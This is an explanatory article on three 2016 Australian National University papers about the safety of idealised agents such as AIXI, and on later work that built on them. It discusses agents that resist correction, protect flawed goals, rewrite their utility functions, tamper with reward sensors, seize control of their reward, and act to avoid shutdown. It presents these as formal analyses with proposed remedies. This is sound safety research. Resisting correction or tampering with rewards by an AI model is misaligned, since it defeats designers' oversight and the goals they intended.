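# Three 2016 papers from the Australian National University on the safety of universal AI

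## What are the three papers, and what problems did they address?

AIXI is a mathematical description of an ideally intelligent agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter first presented in 2000. No computer can run it, because it requires unlimited computation, but it defines exactly what a perfectly rational learner would believe and do. Researchers can use it to prove things about very capable machines before anyone has built one. In July 2016, Hutter and four colleagues at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra published three conference papers that applied AIXI, or the general theory of learning agents around it, to questions of safety.

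In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan, Mayank Daswani and Hutter (2016) asked whether an agent that can rewrite itself will keep the goal its designers gave it. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a way to let an agent learn its goal from rewards without giving it a reason to fake those rewards. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, examined what death could mean for an agent like AIXI and whether such an agent would avoid it.

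All three papers appeared at AGI-16, the ninth conference on artificial general intelligence, held in New York from 16 to 19 July 2016 as part of HLAI 2016, a joint event of four conferences at The New School. They open the proceedings, volume 9782 of Springer's Lecture Notes in Artificial Intelligence, at pages 1–11, 12–22 and 23–32. The volume's editors, Steunebrink, Wang and Goertzel (2016), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, accepted 24 full papers, two short papers and ten posters from 67 submissions. The field was small, and the programme committee, as Steunebrink and colleagues list it, included Hutter, as well as Bill Hibbard, Laurent Orseau and Nate Soares, whose earlier work the ANU papers build on. Longer versions of all three papers appeared online in May and June.

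The self-modification paper grew out of a MIRIx workshop, one of a series of local research meetings supported by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that studies the alignment of advanced AI. The institute's June 2016 newsletter, reposted by the Future of Life Institute (2016), announced all three papers. In *BibTeX of Marcus Hutter*, Hutter lists the self-modification paper as winner of the Kurzweil Prize for Best AGI Paper and links to the conference's 2016 prize page. In 2013, the prize came with $1,000 from the website KurzweilAI.net, according to the AGI Conference's *Prizes* page.

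The prize-winning paper, by Everitt and colleagues, has a modest 11 citations in Scopus, a database of scholarly literature, according to the ANU's research portal. That figure probably misses a good deal of AI safety writing, because Scopus mostly counts journals and proceedings and much of that writing appears elsewhere.

### The agent and its environment

The papers all model an agent and an environment that take turns. At each step the agent picks an action, and the environment returns a percept, which is everything the agent receives at that step. The sequence of actions and percepts so far is the history. A policy maps every possible history to a next action. A belief assigns a probability to each percept that could come next, given a history and a proposed action.

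"Policy" has a wider meaning here than in most of machine learning. A program that gets better at chess with practice keeps the same policy, because the policy is a rule that already specifies what the program will do after each possible course of practice. Only replacing that rule, for example with new source code, changes the policy.

The framework comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards, but Everitt and colleagues drop two of the usual assumptions. The first is the Markov assumption, that the present state contains everything relevant to the future. Without it, the next percept may depend on the whole history. The second is ergodicity, which means roughly that the agent can recover from any mistake. They drop it because a theory of agents that can break themselves or die has to allow for a single bad action doing permanent damage.

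The agent also needs a goal, which the self-modification paper represents as a utility function u that scores each history between 0 and 1. The reward-maximising agent is a special case in which each percept contains a reward and utility equals the last reward received. A "knowledge-seeking" agent instead gets high utility from histories to which its belief assigned low probability. In the wireheading paper, the utility function scores states of the world instead of histories, which strongly affects whether an agent gains anything by fooling itself.

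Because the interaction may go on forever, the agent discounts future utility by a factor γ between 0 and 1. Utility at the first step counts in full, utility at the second is multiplied by γ, utility at the third by γ², and so on. If γ = 0.9, utility ten steps away counts for about a third as much as utility now, and the total can never exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 10. Everything after the first fifty steps can change the total by at most about 0.05.

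The value function puts these pieces together. For an agent that follows policy π, the value of taking action a after history h is

Q(h, a) = E[ u(hae) + γ · V(hae) ]

Here e is the next percept, hae is the history with the new action and percept added, and E averages over the possible percepts according to the agent's belief. V(h) is the value of the history h, which equals Q(h, a) for the action a that π picks there. So the value of an action is the utility of the next step plus the discounted value of the resulting history. An optimal policy has the highest value after every history. When writers in this field say that an agent "wants" something, they mean only that an optimal policy tends to bring it about.

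The formula assumes that the same policy π will choose all later actions and that the same utility function u will score all later steps. These assumptions are harmless unless the agent can modify itself. In that case, the formula must specify which policy and which utility function to use, and the self-modification paper is largely about the consequences of each choice.

### AIXI, and why anyone studies it

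So far the belief could be anything. AIXI is what results from one particular belief, meant for an agent that starts out knowing nothing about its surroundings. The agent considers every environment that a computer program could describe (in the technical sense of "lower semicomputable"), gives more weight to the simpler ones, and adjusts the weights as percepts arrive. Martin and colleagues write this belief, which they call ξ, as a weighted average:

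ξ(e | h, a) = Σ w(ν, h) · ν(e | h, a), where each weight starts at 2^(−K(ν))

The sum runs over all candidate environments ν. K(ν) is the Kolmogorov complexity of ν, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. w(ν, h) is the weight of ν after history h. AIXI is the policy that maximises expected discounted reward, with probabilities given by ξ.

AIXI updates the weights by Bayes' rule. Suppose one environment takes 10 bits to describe and another takes 20. The first starts with 2^10, or 1,024, times the weight of the second. If the second predicts every percept correctly and with certainty, while the first gives each of those percepts a probability of one half, the ratio of their weights halves at every step. The weights are equal after ten steps, and the second is larger after eleven. AIXI can learn any computable environment this way, however poor its first guesses.

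No real machine can do the calculation. Heinisch writes in *Universal agents and utility functions* that it would require infinite computing power and a halting oracle, an imaginary device that tells whether any program will ever stop. Some candidate programs will at some point stop producing percepts, and because of the halting problem, no general method can find and remove all of them. The probabilities that AIXI gives to the possible next percepts may therefore add up to less than 1. Mathematicians call such a probability function a semimeasure. Nobody had given the missing probability its own meaning in the theory of agents until Martin and colleagues proposed that it is the agent's estimate of the chance that it is about to die.

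Only the death paper proves theorems about AIXI itself. The self-modification and wireheading papers concern similar agents, which also maximise expected value under an explicit belief, but their arguments don't depend on that belief being AIXI's ξ.

Everitt and colleagues justify proving theorems about an agent that nobody can build by arguing that perfect rationality may be a limit that agents approach as their intelligence grows, so a theory of the limit can ignore most details of architecture. Martin and colleagues add that anyone who wants methods of control before generally intelligent machines exist must reason without a full specification of those machines, and so must rely mostly on general properties. In the abstract of a 2024 talk, Hutter still presented AIXI and its variants as ideally suited to rigorous work on the safety of superintelligence.

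The limit argument has a gap, though. A theorem about the ideal agent carries over to real machines only if nearly ideal agents behave in nearly the same way, and none of the papers proves that they do. Martin and colleagues say outright that computable agents may behave differently. It also matters whether an idealisation overstates or understates the danger. Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent can make any change to itself at any time. This is cautious, because an agent with no incentive to use that much freedom should be no more dangerous with less of it. But they also assume that the agent knows what each change would do to it, which is not cautious, because a real machine could misjudge a change and ruin itself by accident. They call relaxing that assumption an important next step.

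### Where the questions came from

Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system will have a drive to preserve its goal. A goal is more likely to be achieved if the agent's future self still works towards it, so an agent that cares about the goal has a reason to keep its future self from changing it. If he is right, designers need not worry much that a clever machine will swap a hard goal for an easy one. The self-modification paper is an attempt to make this argument precise and find where it fails.

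Goal preservation is good only if the goal was right in the first place. An agent of Omohundro's kind, given a badly specified utility function, will resist its designers' attempts to replace that function. In 2015, Soares and colleagues used the term "corrigibility" for the property this agent lacks: a corrigible agent lets its designers correct it.

The worry about faked rewards comes from different earlier work. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau compared four universal agents that differed only in their utility functions and in how they weighted future steps. They modelled agents that could tamper with their own percepts, and argued that a reward-maximising agent will do so if it predicts that the tampering will yield full reward. A companion paper from the same year dealt with self-modification and mortality, so Ring and Orseau had touched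 on all three of the ANU group's subjects five years earlier.

In 2012 Hibbard proposed replacing reward maximisers with utility agents, which maximise a function of the state of the world as their internal model represents it. Doctoring the reward signal does nothing to improve that state. Everitt and Hutter compare the two designs using Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that offers perfectly pleasant delusions. The reward-maximising agent would plug itself in, but the utility agent would not. They accept that the utility agent avoids the problem, but point out that somebody has to write down the utility function. That is hard for a goal such as making humans happy, and harder still if the function must take as its input the internal states of a neural network that its designers can't read.

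Daniel Dewey had suggested a way around this in 2011, called value learning. The designers do not specify the true utility function, and the agent tries to infer it from what it observes while acting on its best estimate. This combines the convenience of rewards with the aim of improving the world and not merely the signal. Value learning does not remove the danger by itself, because an agent that learns its goal from evidence may gain by tampering with the evidence so that it points to a goal that is easier to satisfy. Everitt and Hutter's scheme is a version of value learning with a constraint added to remove that incentive.

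### Changing oneself, changing the evidence, and ceasing to exist

Both of Everitt's papers use the example of a chess-playing agent that gives itself a perfect score and so has no reason to play chess. The papers differ in what the agent changes to get that score. In the self-modification paper, the agent plays through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it submit a command replacing its utility function with one that always returns 1. In the wireheading paper, the agent keeps its goal but alters its sensors so that they report the maximum reward whatever happens on the board.

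Formally, a utility function takes a history as input and returns a score. Self-modification changes the function (or the policy), while wireheading, as Everitt and colleagues use the word, changes the function's input. Everitt's (2016) talk on both papers, *Controlling Arbitrarily Intelligent Systems*, used the headings "Utility Modification" and "Sensory Modification".

The distinction matters because a solution to one problem can leave the other unsolved. A chess-playing agent that judges every plan by its present utility function gains nothing by switching to a function that always returns 1, since the present function counts only the harm to its chess. But if its present function is "the last reward received", then rigging the sensor scores extremely well by that function. Everitt and colleagues concede in a footnote that their result does not stop the agent from altering the chess program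 so that it gives rewards for lost games.

Neither model can represent the agent's death. In the self-modification paper, the probabilities the agent assigns to possible next percepts always sum to one, so another percept always comes. In this framework, a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer has only changed its future policy. The wireheading paper considers one action and one reward, so it doesn't model a future that the agent could lose. Martin and colleagues needed a framework in which the interaction between agent and environment can end. They define death as the environment returning no percept. The agent then takes no further action, because a policy can only respond to a history that ends in a percept.

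The papers' subjects overlap in practice. Everitt and colleagues worry most about a "survival agent", which has rewritten its utility function to always return the maximum and from then on tries only to stay in existence. Such a machine could be hard to switch off. How much an agent would lose by being switched off depends on the value it assigns to death, which is always zero for the agents that Martin and colleagues study. Zero is a bad outcome for these agents if the designers chose positive numbers for the rewards, and a good one if they chose negative numbers.

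## Will an agent that can rewrite itself keep its original goal?

Whether the agent keeps its goal depends on how it evaluates changes to itself. Everitt and colleagues proved that a perfectly rational agent keeps pursuing its original goal if it foresees how each change would alter its behaviour and judges the results by its current utility function. An agent that lacks this foresight may damage itself by accident. An agent that judges the future by whatever utility function it will have then has a reason to switch to a goal that is trivially easy to achieve.

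### Actions that choose the next policy

In the usual model of an agent, actions change only the environment. In Everitt and colleagues' model, each action has two parts: a move in the world, such as a chess move, and a choice of the policy that will select the next action. The agent stays the same if it chooses its current policy. The initial policy therefore controls only the first action, which determines the policy that controls the second.

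The agent picks a policy's name rather than the policy itself because actions can't contain every policy. A policy covers every possible history, including histories that record earlier changes of policy. If every policy could appear inside an action, the set of policies would have to be larger than itself, which is impossible. Computer programs make natural names, since a program is a finite string and running it produces a policy. Some policies then have no name, so the agent can't choose them.

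In a second version of the model, the agent chooses its next utility function and then follows a policy that is optimal for that function. This is hardly more restrictive than the first version, because any behaviour is optimal for a utility function that returns 1 whenever the latest action fits that behaviour and 0 otherwise.

Both versions assume what the paper calls modification independence, which means that utility functions and beliefs depend only on the agent's moves in the world and its percepts, never on the changes it has made to itself. For utility functions, this rules out the easy fix of punishing every self-modification. Everitt and colleagues don't want that fix because some changes are useful, such as new code that makes the same decisions faster. A penalty that spared only the useful changes would be hard to write. For beliefs, the assumption means that the environment can't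 react to what is inside the agent. That is reasonable for a sealed computer, but less so if people or other programs can read the agent's code.

### Three ways to value a change

Everitt and colleagues compare three ways of settling which utility function judges the future and which policy the agent expects to act in it. Write u and π for the agent's present utility function and policy, and u′ and π′ for the ones that its action a would install:

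Hedonistic: Q(h, a) = E[ u′(hae) + γ · V(hae), with π acting ]

Ignorant: Q(h, a) = E[ u(hae) + γ · V(hae), with π acting ]

Realistic: Q(h, a) = E[ u(hae) + γ · V(hae), with π′ acting ]

The ignorant and realistic versions of V use the present function u at all later steps, while the hedonistic version uses whichever function the agent has at each step.

The chess-playing agent that can set its own utility to 1 illustrates the difference. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and honest play yields a utility of 0.6 per step. After the switch, the agent would value all moves equally, so suppose its play would yield only 0.1 per step under the original utility function. An agent that doesn't modify itself expects a total of 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6, whichever value function it uses.

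The hedonistic agent applies the new function from the moment of the switch, so it expects a total of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The ignorant agent uses the original function and predicts that it will keep following its present policy, so it expects 6 whether or not it switches. For the realistic agent, the switch takes effect only at the next step, so it counts 0.6 for the present move and 0.1 for each move after that. Its total is 0.6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5.

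| Agent | Utility function that judges the future | Policy expected to act | Value of switching | Value of not switching | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The new one | The present one | 10 | 6 | Cares only about survival |
| Ignorant | The present one | The present one | 6 | 6 | Damages itself by accident |
| Realistic | The present one | The new one | 1.5 | 6 | Resists correction |

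Everitt and colleagues judge every agent by the original utility it actually collects. By that standard, the switch yields 1.5 for all three agents, and only the realistic agent predicts this correctly.

### What the theorems establish

Theorem 14 generalises the hedonistic case. After any history, a hedonistic agent acts optimally by switching to a utility function that always returns 1, whatever move it makes in the world at the same time. This earns it 1/(1 − γ), the highest score any policy can get. Everitt and colleagues note that the same result holds even if the agent correctly predicts how its new self will act. The problem is that the agent uses the new function to judge its future.

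According to Theorem 15, two policies that differ only in a single self-modification have the same ignorant value. An ignorant agent therefore has no reason either to modify itself or to avoid doing so, and it may adopt a terrible policy because its value calculation doesn't penalize the change. Designers who think of their agent as separate from the world will typically build an ignorant one.

The main result, Theorem 16, is that if the initial policy is optimal by the realistic value function, every policy the agent later adopts will also choose actions that are optimal by the original utility function. For the proof, suppose that the policy in charge acts optimally but selects a successor that would act badly after some possible percept. The agent assigns every percept a positive probability, so this flaw lowers the expected value of selecting that successor. The successor can't make up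 the loss after other percepts, because the initial policy already does as well as possible after each of them. Selecting the initial policy would therefore have had a strictly higher expected value, which contradicts the assumption that the policy in charge acts optimally. So the successor acts optimally too, and the same argument applies to its own successor.

This guarantee covers only the path the agent actually takes. A chess agent might adopt a policy that plays absurdly after an opening it never chooses, since that flaw shouldn't affect its actual play. But if a hardware fault made it play that opening anyway, Theorem 16 would guarantee nothing about the rest of the game.

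Bill Hibbard proved an earlier result that looks similar in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012). His Proposition 4 states that an optimal agent will never change its policy if the discount factor is constant and the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program. He also assumed that the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement, and asked why it would go to the effort otherwise. The result depends heavily on this assumption, because many possible changes are worth exactly as much as keeping the current policy, and the assumption rules them all out.

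Everitt and colleagues drop the convention. Their agent may break ties however it likes, and every change it makes to itself is still harmless. Hibbard proved that a safe optimal policy exists, whereas Theorem 16 covers all optimal policies. A designer who can't control how the agent breaks ties needs the stronger result. Everitt and colleagues point out that Hibbard's statement is true even of ignorant agents. The "if and only if" in their abstract is therefore slightly too strong, because an ignorant agent would also be safe if it always broke ties in favour of not modifying itself.

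Everitt and colleagues admit that the good performance of realistic agents is "nearly tautological", because the realistic value function is defined as the original utility that the agent will really obtain. The practical lesson is about what to build. It comes with three costs, all of which they list:

- If the original utility function is wrong, the agent will resist correction.
- If the designers meant the utility function to change as the agent learns, the agent has a reason to turn itself into one that no longer learns.
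- If the designers make the agent try unpromising actions now and then, so that it doesn't get stuck with a false picture of the world, the agent may remove that habit, since exploring usually lowers expected utility.

In each case the agent is protecting its present goal from something that its designers wanted.

### Agents that choose slightly badly

Theorem 16 requires perfect optimisation. It would be convenient if an almost perfect agent were almost as safe, but Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, proved that it need not be. They considered an agent whose expected value at the start is at most ε below the best possible. By step t, the expected future value that it has thrown away, measured from step t onwards, can be as large as

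min( ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ) )

The reason is discounting. A loss of δ at step t counts as γ^(t−1) · δ at the start, so an agent that is allowed an error of ε at the start can lose up to ε/γ^(t−1) at step t. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the permitted loss is about 0.1 at step 23 and about 1 at step 45. At step 67 it reaches the maximum of 10, which is all the reward the agent could still have earned.

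Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that comes close to this bound. Each of its policies replaces itself with the next, and all of them act well until a certain step, after which their successors do nothing useful. With the numbers above, the agent acts perfectly for 66 steps and never does anything useful again. Measured from the first step, the loss is just under 0.01.

Self-modification is not strictly necessary for this kind of failure, since a single fixed policy could also prescribe 66 good steps followed by idleness. But an agent that makes a fresh choice at every step, and always comes within ε of the best, never stands to lose more than ε. An agent that can rewrite itself may discard the machinery that makes those fresh choices.

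Other kinds of error don't compound this way. Tětek and colleagues also studied agents that optimise perfectly but have slightly wrong utility functions, beliefs or discount factors. With γ = 0.9, an agent whose utility function is never wrong by more than 0.01 loses at most 0.2 in utility from any step onwards. An agent whose probabilities for the next percept are off by at most 0.01 loses at most about 1.65. These bounds are the same at step 1,000 as at step 1, because a perfect optimiser won't adopt a policy that looks worse by its own nearly correct standards. They are reassuring only if the errors are small everywhere, and a badly specified goal may be nearly right in most situations but disastrously wrong in a few.

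All these figures are worst cases. Tětek and colleagues don't predict that a typical agent would decay exponentially, and they expect a model with random errors to need a quite different analysis. The decay also matters only to someone who discounts the distant future less than the agent does. They think this would often be the case, because designers may make the agent discount only to keep the computation manageable.

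### Turning the idea into algorithms

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues applied the idea to ordinary reinforcement learning, where the reward function is typically a program on a computer that the agent might be able to reach. An agent using what they call current-reward-function optimisation simulates possible futures and scores them all with its current reward function, including futures in which that function has changed. They trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial.

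The rule still leaves open whether the agent should take into account that its later selves may follow a different reward function. An agent that does so is the same as the realistic agent of 2016, while one that plans as if it will stay in control behaves like the ignorant agent. This ignorance was a defect in 2016, but the 2021 paper finds a use for it.

In the paper's example, an agent on a small grid pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the mistake. The agent can also step on two tiles that directly change the rewards for rocks and diamonds. An ordinary reward-maximising agent sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything. The realistic agent avoids both the user and the tiles and gathers rocks. The ignorant agent has no reason to avoid the user or to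 touch the tiles, so the user corrects its reward function and it gathers diamonds.

So the same ignorance that lets an agent damage itself by accident also lets its user correct it. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on whether protecting the reward function from accidents matters more than being able to change it. They also break modification independence into three assumptions: the reward function doesn't directly affect the world, it carries no information about how the world will develop, and it scores states of the world, not future reward functions. Each can fail in practice; for example, an agent might rewrite its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate.

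None of this work tested the idea on standard learning algorithms. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) did so by treating each new piece of experience as a proposed self-modification. When a reward differs enough from the agent's prediction, the method briefly trains two copies of the agent, one with the new experience and one without. It then estimates how well each copy would do, using the agent's current reward model and value estimates. The agent keeps the experience only if the copy trained on it scores at least as well as the other.

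Opryshko and colleagues tested the method on four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks in the physics engine MuJoCo, with ten random seeds for each. Every task contained a false source of reward. In one gridworld, the agent is supposed to move a box upwards but gets +5 for pressing a cell at the bottom. In one robot task, an arm gets +50 for staying in a small region. The standard algorithms learned to exploit these rewards. Agents trained with the new method eventually performed about as well as agents trained directly on the true objective, even though the method has no access to that objective.

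The method needs starting data that contain no such exploits, because otherwise the agent has no standard for recognising them. The researchers collected the gridworld data in versions of the tasks without the false reward. For the robots, random movement was enough, since it rarely triggered the exploit. Without this initial training, the method did no better than the standard algorithm in the box-moving task. One gridworld also required a model of the environment that stayed accurate despite a deceptive observation.

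A further test suggests that the accept-or-reject rule accounts for only part of the agents' success. When Opryshko and colleagues removed the rule and froze the reward model learned from the clean data, the agents still matched those trained on the true objective in five of the seven tasks. The rule mattered where the frozen model contained errors, but it can't reject an exploit that the agent already values, so a mistake in the original goal remains, as it does in the theory.

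The realistic agent can calculate the exact value of any change to itself, but no real checking procedure can do that in general. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) proved that no program that always finishes can approve every improvement to an agent and reject everything else. For any checker that always finishes, there is a candidate that runs the checker on itself, then performs well if rejected and badly if approved.

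Time limits restore the guarantee, but only for performance within the limit. In an example from Moser and colleagues, worked out here for ten tasks, the first version of an agent solves all ten, but too slowly to get any credit. Each update makes one task fast enough to count and breaks another. After five updates, the measured score has risen from 0 to 5, but the number of tasks the agent can solve given enough time has fallen from 10 to 5. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) argues that a better validation score is not enough unless the range of models the agent can turn itself into stays limited relative to its data.

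### An agent inside its own world

In the 2016 model, which Tětek and colleagues also use, the agent changes itself through a special part of its action. They call this setting dualistic and note that self-modification may be impossible to define for an agent that is part of its environment. AIXI is separated from its environment even more completely. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to someone playing a video game, who sees the screen and presses the buttons but doesn't expect the game to rewrite the player. AIXI can't simply add itself to the worlds it considers, because its own decisions are harder to compute than any of those worlds.

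The most obvious fix is to have the agent predict its own actions and percepts as a single sequence produced by one unknown program. Researchers had generally assumed that this would fail. Wyeth and Hutter showed that it can fail even in a trivial world where each percept copies the action before it. For some sequences of actions, the agent never reliably learns this rule, although it would with AIXI's ordinary belief.

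These sequences are uncomputable and chosen to cause problems, and nobody knows whether the repaired agent would ever produce one through its own choices. Wyeth and Hutter also found that rescaling the agent's probabilities so that they add up to 1 lets it learn any deterministic environment that keeps producing percepts. Whether this extends to environments that involve chance is an open problem.

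They see more promise in giving the agent and the worlds it considers access to the same imaginary device, a "reflective oracle", so that the agent can reason about worlds that contain agents like itself. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, use such oracles to build ideal agents that predict their own actions as part of the universe, mainly to study how similar agents can cooperate. The question of self-modification remains open even with reflective oracles. Wyeth and Hutter point out that the oracle-based version of AIXI still has unlimited computing power, so it is not clear how it would treat the chance to improve itself.

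## Can an agent learn its goal from rewards without faking them?

Everitt and Hutter proved that, in a simplified setting, an agent learning its goal from rewards gains nothing by faking them if it can take only actions whose predicted rewards match its beliefs about the goal. It is hard to give a real agent the beliefs that the proof assumes.

### Why treating reward as evidence is not enough

In Everitt and Hutter's model, the agent takes a single action a, which leads to a state of the world s. A principal, such as the judge of a chess game, looks at the state and rewards it according to the true utility function u*, which the agent doesn't know. This "inner reward" passes through the agent's sensors, so what the agent observes is

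r = d(u*(s))

where d is the delusion function, itself part of the state s. Working sensors leave the inner reward unchanged. If the agent has rigged its sensors, d might return 1 whatever the judge decides.

The agent has two separate sets of beliefs, B and C. B covers what the agent will observe. It gives the probability B(s | a) that action a leads to state s, and the probability B(r | s) of then seeing reward r. C covers the goal, and assigns a probability C(u) to each candidate utility function u. The probability C(r | s) of a reward is then the total probability of the candidates that assign r to s. A chess agent that has no idea which positions are good may consider every reward equally likely under C, but be certain under B that a rigged sensor will show 1. The scheme uses this mismatch to detect wireheading.

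After seeing a reward, the agent updates C by Bayes' rule, treating the observed reward as if it were the inner one. The value of an action is the utility that the agent expects to assign to the result after this update:

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · B(r | s) · C(u | s, r) · u(s)

The sum runs over all states, rewards and candidates. Every candidate that remains after the update assigns r to the state, so their average is r, and V(a) is the expected reward. An agent that maximises V without other constraints therefore behaves like an ordinary reward maximiser, provided that each reward it expects fits at least one candidate.

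Everitt and Hutter illustrate this with a chess agent that loses on purpose. The game can end in a neutral position or a loss, and two candidate utility functions both assign 0 to the neutral position. The true one, u1, assigns −1 to a loss, while u2 assigns +1. The agent gives u1 probability 2/3 and u2 probability 1/3. If it loses and rigs its sensor to show +1, the fake reward rules out u1, and the agent becomes certain that losing was the goal. It values this plan at 1, compared with 0 for the neutral position. The trick works only if the agent loses, because neither candidate assigns +1 to the neutral position.

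### The constraint and the proof

Everitt and Hutter's remedy is to limit the agent to consistency-preserving (CP) actions. An action is CP if, in every state s that it might lead to,

B(r | s) = C(r | s) for every reward r

The designers only need to be able to query the agent's two beliefs. They don't have to list the forbidden kinds of tampering or find the sensors in the agent's internal representation of the world.

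The proof first shows that the agent can't expect a CP action to shift its beliefs about the goal in any particular direction. By Bayes' rule, C(u | s, r) equals C(u) · C(r | s, u) / C(r | s), where C(r | s, u) is 1 if u assigns r to s and 0 otherwise. For a CP action, B(r | s) cancels C(r | s), so the average belief in u after the reward is

Σ B(r | s) · C(u | s, r) = Σ C(u) · C(r | s, u) = C(u)

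The last step holds because u assigns exactly one reward to each state. Putting this into the value function gives Theorem 14:

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · C(u) · u(s)

The observed reward no longer affects how the agent ranks CP actions. The agent ranks them only by the states they lead to, which it judges by its current beliefs about the goal.

The agent can still learn, because only the average of its possible future beliefs has to stay the same. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in a fridge, where seeing milk is evidence that there is some but deciding to look is not. Wireheading would be equivalent to holding a picture of milk in front of one's eyes while opening the door.

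The middle step of the proof adapts a principle that *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) calls conservation of expected ethics. Armstrong imagines an agent that is evenly split on whether it ought to bake cakes or kill people, and can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. It could ask its programmers, and it predicts that they would say cake. Asking would therefore lead to one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, it stays undecided and values three deaths at half of 3, or 1.5, so it doesn't ask. The principle rules out such an agent by requiring that no action change the expected probability of any candidate goal. An agent can meet this requirement and still avoid statements that mix facts with values, such as "the moral option is the harder one", so Armstrong also proposed a stronger version, in which the expected probability must stay the same given any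 fact.

Armstrong's condition applies to the agent's beliefs, so an agent that can predict the answer should already believe it. Everitt and Hutter use their condition to filter actions. A filter alone would not have helped the cake agent, because it would have forbidden asking the question. They avoid this by also assuming that B and C agree wherever the sensors work, so an agent that can predict an honest answer has already taken it into account.

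### Checking the chess example

With the constraint in place, the chess agent values a loss at 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3. The neutral position is still worth 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to lose.

Everitt and Hutter add that two kinds of sensor tampering are CP in this example: fixing the reward at 0 and flipping its sign. That is true in the neutral position, where the reward is 0 anyway, but not after a loss:

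| Sensor after a loss | Chance of seeing −1 | Chance of seeing 0 | Chance of seeing +1 | CP? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | Yes |
| Fixed at +1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | No |
| Fixed at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
| Sign flipped | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | No |

The slip doesn't affect Theorem 14, which holds for whatever actions pass the test. But the sign flip would pass if the two candidates were equally likely. The agent would then have no incentive to flip the sign, but if it did and lost, it would become certain of the wrong goal.

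Everitt and Hutter acknowledge that their theorem removes only the incentive to tamper. They argue that tampering usually takes deliberate effort, so an agent that gains nothing from it will have more useful things to do. They also expect the agent to prefer an informative signal, and altering a signal can never make it more informative. This second argument doesn't help against a sign flip, which preserves all the information but reverses its meaning.

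They also tested the scheme on a toy problem with 20 states. Each state combined one of five situations with one of four sensor settings: working, sign flipped, fixed at −3 or fixed at 3. The problem had seven possible rewards, from −3 to 3, and ten candidate utility functions. The agent could go straight to any state. An ordinary reward maximiser always chose a state with the sensor fixed at 3. For the CP agent, under most parameter settings, only states with working sensors passed the test, so sign flips usually failed it, as they do in the table.

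The CP agent had to work out C from B. In a state where the sensors are known to work, the predicted probability of each reward must equal the total weight of the candidates that assign that reward. This gives linear equations for the ten unknown weights, and two well-chosen states were enough to solve them. The experiment confirms the algebra but provides little evidence about real agents, because Everitt and Hutter built B from a correct description of what each sensor setting does.

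### What the proof takes for granted

The assumption that B and C agree wherever the sensors work is the hardest to satisfy. Designers could start from C and derive B, but they would need to specify how every state of the sensors affects the reward. Everitt and Hutter consider this unrealistic, and point out that anyone who could do it could tell the agent to maximise the inner reward instead. Starting from B, as in the toy problem, requires a few trusted states and a finite list of candidates that includes a good fit. Everitt and Hutter leave open how much goes wrong if the fit is only approximate.

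The CP test is also very strict, because it covers every state that an action might lead to, however improbable. Suppose the agent believes that every action has a one-in-a-billion chance of leaving its sensor stuck at 1. Then, unless the goal assigns 1 to all those states with certainty, no action is CP and the agent may do nothing. Everitt and Hutter assume that at least one CP action exists, and suggest that future work might require B and C to match only on average over states.

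Extending the model beyond a single action raises another problem. An agent that maximised its current best guess about the goal at each step would have no reason to fake rewards, but it would have a reason to stop its future self from learning, like the realistic agent in the self-modification paper. The CP agent is meant to avoid this by judging actions by what it will believe after the reward arrives, but the 2016 theorem doesn't establish that this works.

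Finally, some candidate utility functions may assign high utility to delusion. The simplest is "utility is whatever reward the sensor shows". This candidate fits every reward the agent could see, so no evidence counts against it. If all the candidates were of this kind, fixing the sensor at the maximum would pass the CP test and have the highest possible value. Everitt and Hutter therefore prefer candidates that ignore the state of the sensors. If tampering can change a candidate's score by at most ε, the agent can gain at most ε from it. They also suggest that candidates that assign high utility to delusion may have too little initial probability to matter.

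*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) gives less reason for optimism about such candidates, arguing that an idealised agent can never separate a message about its goal from the thing the message refers to. If people send the agent a large reward because something in the world pleases them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward was what pleased them. No observation can refute this, so the agent has a reason to take control of its own reward.

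### Rewards that go wrong by accident

Everitt and Hutter also assume that the sensors fail only when the agent deliberately causes it. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues dropped this assumption in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). One of their examples is a house robot that discovers it can short-circuit its reward sensor by standing in the shower, which produces the maximum reading.

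The first result is that no agent can cope with unknown and unlimited corruption of its rewards. For any explanation of the rewards it sees, there is an opposite explanation in which the good states are bad and corruption hides the difference. The robot can't tell whether the false reward comes from the shower or from baking cakes. Any agent's worst-case shortfall from the best possible policy is therefore at least half that of the worst agent.

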